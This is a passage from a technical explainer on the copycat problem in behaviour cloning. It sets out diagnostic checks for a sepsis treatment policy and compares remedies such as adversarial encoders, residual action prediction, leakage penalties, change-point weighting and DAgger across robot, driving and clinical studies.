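|---|---|---|
| 1. Find out from the simulator's scripts which four hours input_4hourly covers | The window before the decision | The current window: the input contains the clinicians' present choice |
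| 2. Compare the chosen fluid level with the level of input_4hourly in every state | Usually equal or one level apart | Usually further apart: the policy doesn't follow the persistence rule in the simulator |
| 3. Reduce input_4hourly to five typical doses and recalculate survival | Survival stays near 0.875 | A large fall: the network probably uses exact doses to identify clusters |
| 4. Vary the last dose, along with the running totals, and keep the measurements fixed | The chosen level rises with the dose | A fall: the policy compensates for earlier fluid. No change: the importance scores may come from impossible patients |
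| 5. Worsen the measurements and keep the treatment history fixed | The chosen level barely moves | A clear response: the patient's condition still affects the choice |
| 6. Repeat checks 3 to 5 on several newly trained networks | The same pattern in most networks | Different patterns: the result depends on the training run |
| 7. Add the last treatment to each state and change the hospital's routine | Survival falls further below the new maximum | Survival stays near the maximum: the dependence holds under that change |

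The timing of input_4hourly has to be checked first because it changes what every later result means. If input_4hourly covers the current window, a rising pattern in check 4 would show that the network copies a dose the clinicians have already chosen for that window.

Checks 2 to 5 need only the existing network and simulator. Checks 3 and 4 are most informative together. If survival stays high with five typical doses and the chosen level rises steadily with the recorded dose, the policy is much more likely to be copying doses than using them to identify clusters. A clear response in check 5 would still limit that conclusion, because a policy can stay near the last dose for most patients and depart from it when someone deteriorates.

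Check 7 is the only one that tests whether the dependence is spurious. Survival can fall in this check without copying, because the lookup policy would also fail if doses and conditions were no longer correlated. The check also needs the most data, and if the records are too sparse, researchers would need data from a hospital where doctors follow a different routine for giving fluid.

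## What reduces reliance on past treatment, and at what cost?

If those checks show that a policy copies past doses, its developers can change its inputs, the information its network keeps internally, its training data or the environment it trains in. All these changes weaken the link between the last dose and the next one. Where that link is partly sound, weakening it also removes some useful guidance.

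### Deleting or hiding the last dose

The simplest remedy is deleting past treatment from the inputs, but this would be dangerous in an insulin pump. In the earlier example, two users had the same glucose reading, but the right dose was 1 unit for the user with insulin still active and 6 units for the other. A policy with no record of earlier insulin has to give both users the same dose. If it learned from equal numbers of each kind of user by minimizing squared error, it would give 3.5 units, 2.5 too many for the user with active insulin. The sepsis policies that Lu and colleagues trained without past doses also recommended too much treatment.

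Removing history from a policy's input can do more harm than the copying it prevents. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, trained policies to imitate a simulated driver from 100 hours of recordings and tested them on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. In dense traffic, a policy that saw only the current camera image, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving, completed 13 drives on average. One that saw the last seven images completed 34, even though it often failed to restart after stopping for an obstacle.

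Developers can instead hide past information at random during training, a method called input dropout. It helped little in these experiments. When Chuang and colleagues hid past images half the time, their model completed 36 drives, about the same as without dropout. Wen and colleagues found that dropout earned less reward than plain cloning with history on five of six simulated robots. They point out that its inventors used it where the misleading information was in a single input, whereas in their robots it was spread over many inputs.

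The last dose in a hospital record is closer to a single input, but dropout could still fail there. In the earlier example with two doses and one vital sign, a network that can detect when the dose is hidden learns to follow the vital sign in those cases and to repeat the dose when it is visible. When the policy is used, the dose is always visible, so the policy still copies it.

The result is stranger if training records a hidden dose as "low", as some datasets code a missing dose as zero. Suppose half of all doses are hidden this way. A recorded "high" is always genuine, so the policy repeats it whatever the vital sign shows. Two-thirds of recorded "lows" are hidden values, so a "low" has a weight of only 0.55 in log-odds. The vital sign has a weight of 1.39, so after a "low" the policy follows the vital sign. The policy therefore starts the high dose when the vital sign indicates it and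 then never lowers it.

### Removing only the excess information

Three methods keep the same inputs but change what the network extracts from them. They treat the network as an encoder, which compresses the inputs into a summary e, and a decoder, which uses e to choose an action. Below, a is the expert's current action and a′ is the previous one.

Wen and colleagues added an adversary, a further network that learns to predict a′ from e. Training rewards the encoder for making this prediction fail. Hiding a′ completely would be harmful, though, because a′ and a are usually similar, and a summary that predicts a well also reveals a good deal about a′. They therefore gave the adversary a as an extra input. The encoder then gains nothing by hiding what a already reveals about a′, and the penalty falls only on the excess. The encoder and decoder minimize, and the adversary maximizes,

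L(decoder(e), a) + λ · KL − α · L(adversary(e, a), a′).

L is the prediction error, and λ and α set the strength of the other two terms. KL is an information bottleneck: the encoder adds noise to the summary and pays a penalty for each bit that gets through. (The adversary sees the summary without the noise.)

With this objective, the insulin policy can work. The encoder can pass on the right dose, 1 or 6 units, without penalty, because a already contains all the information the dose carries about earlier insulin.

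This works because the pump's inputs determine the right dose exactly. With noisier measurements, some loss remains. At full strength, the penalty makes the policy's choice independent of a′ among all cases with the same a. For any dose the clinician chose, the policy must then be right equally often whether the clinician had just switched to that dose or was continuing it. In the earlier example with two doses and two vital signs, the best policy that meets this condition compares as follows with the best predictor:

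| Policy | Right at change points | Right elsewhere | Right when acting on its own doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the last dose and both signs | 64% | 96% | 90% |
| Meets the condition | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The method improves accuracy at change points by discarding information the last dose, a′, gave about the patient's condition. Hiding a′ completely would lose even more, because the vital signs are correlated with a′ and the encoder would have to discard part of what they show. A smaller α gives a compromise between accuracy at change points and keeping this information.

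Wen and colleagues withheld the six robots' velocity readings in their tests, so a policy needed successive observations to work out how a robot was moving. On Hopper, their method earned an average reward of 1,086, compared with 293 for plain cloning with history and 1,780 for the expert. On the two-legged Walker2d, it earned 1,296, compared with 592 for plain cloning with history and 2,428 for the expert. It helped much less on Humanoid, where it earned 671 and the expert earned 4,963. When the adversary did not receive a, the method's reward fell to 322 on Hopper but stayed as high as before on Walker2d.

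The method made predictions worse. On held-out Hopper recordings, a version without the bottleneck had almost eleven times the error of plain cloning. A developer who chose whichever policy agreed more with the expert would therefore pick plain cloning, which copies past actions.

#### Predicting the change in action

Adversarial training worked poorly with camera images. In dense traffic it completed 31 drives, slightly fewer than plain cloning. Chuang and colleagues replaced it with residual action prediction, which uses two connected streams. The first learns to predict the change in action, a − a′, from the image history. The second chooses the action from the current image and the first stream's internal features, m. The second stream's errors aren't used to train the first, so they can't lead it to pass on the previous action, a′.

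The aim is to maximize I(m; a | a′), the information that m gives about the current action beyond what the previous one gives. This is hard to compute, so they maximize a lower bound:

I(m; a | a′) ≥ H(a − a′ | a′) − H(a − a′ | m),

where H(y | z) is the uncertainty about y that remains once z is known. The data fix the first term. The better m predicts the change, the smaller the second term and the higher the bound.

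This policy completed 52 drives in dense traffic, compared with 34 for plain cloning. In an unfamiliar town, it completed 26, compared with 15 for plain cloning. To test directly for copying, Chuang and colleagues took scenes where the car was moving and the policy's action was to keep driving. They then replaced the past images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. After this change, plain cloning switched to staying still in 41 percent of cases, and the new policy did so in 16 percent.

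The features in m have lost information needed for driving, and policies that used them without the current image completed no drives. The two-stream design may also matter more than the objective. The policy still completed 47 drives when the first stream learned to predict a′, which it was supposed to leave out.

Predicting changes in dose might hide less about past doses in medicine. With five dose levels, a patient on the highest can only stay there or go down, and one on none can only stay there or go up, so a network predicts the change better if it keeps information about the last dose. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective isn't guaranteed to remove all information about a′.

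#### Penalizing leakage directly

In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, criticized the adversarial method for estimating leakage from below. If the adversary is poorly trained, a summary full of information about a′ looks clean. Their past-action leakage regularization needs no adversary. It minimizes

cloning loss + α · HSCIC(e, a′ | a).

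HSCIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion, uses functions called kernels to measure how similar two cases are. Among cases with similar a, it measures how much the pairings of e and a′ differ from those expected if the two were unrelated. With suitable kernels, its average is zero only if e carries no information about a′ beyond what a gives. This is the same condition as before, so it has the same drawback when measurements are noisy.

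They tested nine settings, each scored from 0 to 100. Eight paired one of four simulated robots with a history of two or four observations, and the ninth was a driving task. The largest gain over plain cloning was on Walker2d with two observations, where the score rose from 53.0 to 79.8. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the score with four observations barely changed (64.4 to 64.6).

All the methods Seo and colleagues compared were sensitive to the choice of α, and the value that removed the most leakage did not always perform best. They chose α by running trained policies in the simulator and leave open how to choose it from recorded data alone. A hospital would have only recorded data, and the usual scores on such data favour policies that copy past treatment.

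### Changing the training data

Change-point weighting makes errors count more where the expert's action changes unexpectedly. In the example with two doses and one vital sign, the last dose has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Counting each change point w times reduces these odds to 9/w. The vital sign has odds of 4 to 1, so it outweighs the last dose once w exceeds 2.25. At w = 9, the last dose has no influence. When w exceeds 36, the policy switches dose in every window, regardless of the vital sign.

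In hospital records, many change points would be artifacts of how doses are grouped into levels. A rise from 170 to 190 millilitres of fluid counts as a change because it crosses the boundary between levels 2 and 3, but a rise from 190 to 500 does not, because both doses fall in level 3. Giving heavy weight to such artifacts would train a policy to reproduce noise.

DAgger, the best-known version of expert correction, runs the policy, asks an expert for the right action in the states it reached, and retrains on the answers. The new data include histories in which the last action was a mistake, so repeating that action no longer predicts the expert's choice. When Wen and colleagues tested DAgger on Walker2d, it got a reward of 701 with 100 questions to the expert and 2,170 with 1,000, compared with 1,296 for their own method.

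The next table compares results from three papers. A dash means that the paper did not report the method on that task.

| Method | Hopper reward (Wen and colleagues) | Drives completed in dense traffic (Chuang and colleagues) | Driving score (Seo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current observation only | 275 | 13.1 | – |
| Cloning with history | 293 | 34.1 | 52.5 |
| Input dropout | 223 | 35.6 | – |
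| Change-point weighting | – | 41.9 | 66.6 |
| Adversary | 1,086 | 31.2 | 57.1 |
| Residual action prediction | – | 52.0 | 25.3 |
| Leakage penalty | – | – | 72.9 |
| Expert correction | 1,120 (1,000 questions) | 42.7 (150,000 questions) | – |

These results do not support a general ranking of the methods. Among those that use only recorded data, each paper's own method ranks first in its column. Residual action prediction is the best method in one driving test and the worst in the other, and it scored below plain cloning in all nine of Seo and colleagues' settings. This may be partly because their driving policies used image features from a fixed, pretrained network as inputs. Their result for change-point weighting is uncertain because they describe the method as favouring predictable actions, while Chuang and colleagues describe the opposite.

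### Robots that need more of the past

Results from 2025 and 2026 give reason to doubt that removing information is the right aim. Torne and colleagues instead trained diffusion policies to reproduce their own past actions. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as delivering exactly two scoops, their policies succeeded 70 percent of the time on average, against 15 percent for policies without history. Policies that had the history but not the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. An adversary that hid past actions would probably have made these policies worse, so developers need to know whether a policy overuses or underuses the past before they choose a remedy.

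Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *BPP*. They argue that the main problem is coverage, because demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of the histories a robot can encounter, and a better loss function doesn't add the missing ones. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit password. They gave the network what should have been an ideal extra loss, which trained it to track how many buttons it had pressed. The network did this better on new expert demonstrations, but when the robot acted for itself, its accuracy at this fell from 86 to 18 percent, and its success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. That loss made the network keep information, so the result is only indirect evidence against penalties that remove it.

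One remedy is to replace the full history with a few key moments, such as each button press, selected by a vision-language model. Many different histories then reduce to the same input. Reported success rates on real robots were 70 percent higher than those of the best alternative. In sepsis, running totals of past doses have a similar effect. Patients who received 700, 400 and 100 millilitres have the same total as those who received 400, 700 and 100, so a policy can learn from both groups at once. Someone still has to decide which events matter, and a total leaves out the timing of each dose.

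### What carries over to medicine

The three representation methods were tested on simulated robots and cars, where a failed policy harms no one and developers can try again with another α. For treatment records, developers could choose α based on accuracy at change points, as long as they also check for needless switching.

The usual form of expert correction would let a faulty policy treat patients until it reached the states that need correcting. It would be safer to show clinicians recorded cases in which the last dose has been altered and the running totals and SOFA score changed to match. Their answers would provide examples in which the past dose and the patient's condition vary separately. At two minutes per case, 1,000 answers would take about 33 hours, and the 150,000 used in the driving study would take 5,000 hours. The answers would also be clinicians' opinions, unsupported by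 patient outcomes.

The most direct remedy is to train the policy in a suitable environment. Seo and colleagues cite earlier work that found interaction with the environment necessary and sufficient to stop a policy from repeating its actions. Zhou and colleagues could give a car a new destination and still simulate the consequences correctly, because the roads and the car's motion don't depend on why it is going there. A sepsis simulator could likewise start patients in the same condition with different past doses, but hospital records contain few such patients, so there is little evidence of how they would respond.

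Gross suggests retraining the sepsis policy with other loss functions. One candidate would be a leakage penalty with input_4hourly in place of a′ and the calculated optimal treatment in place of a. Many networks can probably reach the maximum survival in ICU-Sepsis, so the penalty might select one that relies less on past fluid without lowering survival in the simulator. But simulated survival couldn't be used to show that the new network was better, because it would be the same for both networks.

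Another approach makes the dependence visible without reducing it. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, imitated clinicians with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a short series of questions about the patient. In rheumatoid arthritis, the previous treatment dominated much of a standard tree, which then repeated many of the same questions for each earlier drug. They therefore built one tree for the probability s that the clinician switches treatment, and another for the probability q(k) of choosing treatment k after a switch:

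P(k) = 1 − s if k is the previous treatment, and s · q(k) otherwise.

This approach, with a third tree for the first visit, raised the AUROC from 92.0 to 94.9 percent in arthritis. It did not improve the AUROC in sepsis (86.9 and 86.8 percent), where staff adjust doses continuously and seldom make a separate decision to switch.

The switching tree shows where clinicians tend to repeat the previous treatment. For one large group of arthritis patients, the probability of switching, s, was generally below 7 percent, so a policy that always picks the most common choice follows the persistence rule for that whole group. A doctor can see this in the tree and judge whether it makes sense.

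Matsson and colleagues also tried adding a constant to s, the probability of switching treatment. If s is 0.07, adding 0.3 raises the chance of a switch to 37 percent, although continuing is still the most common choice. They estimated that more switching would reduce disease activity in most versions of the policy, but the estimates became much less certain as the constant grew. Because the constant is the same for every patient, the policy continues the current treatment less often but doesn't respond more to the patient's condition. To make it more responsive, developers would have to raise s only in the branches of the tree where patients are doing badly.
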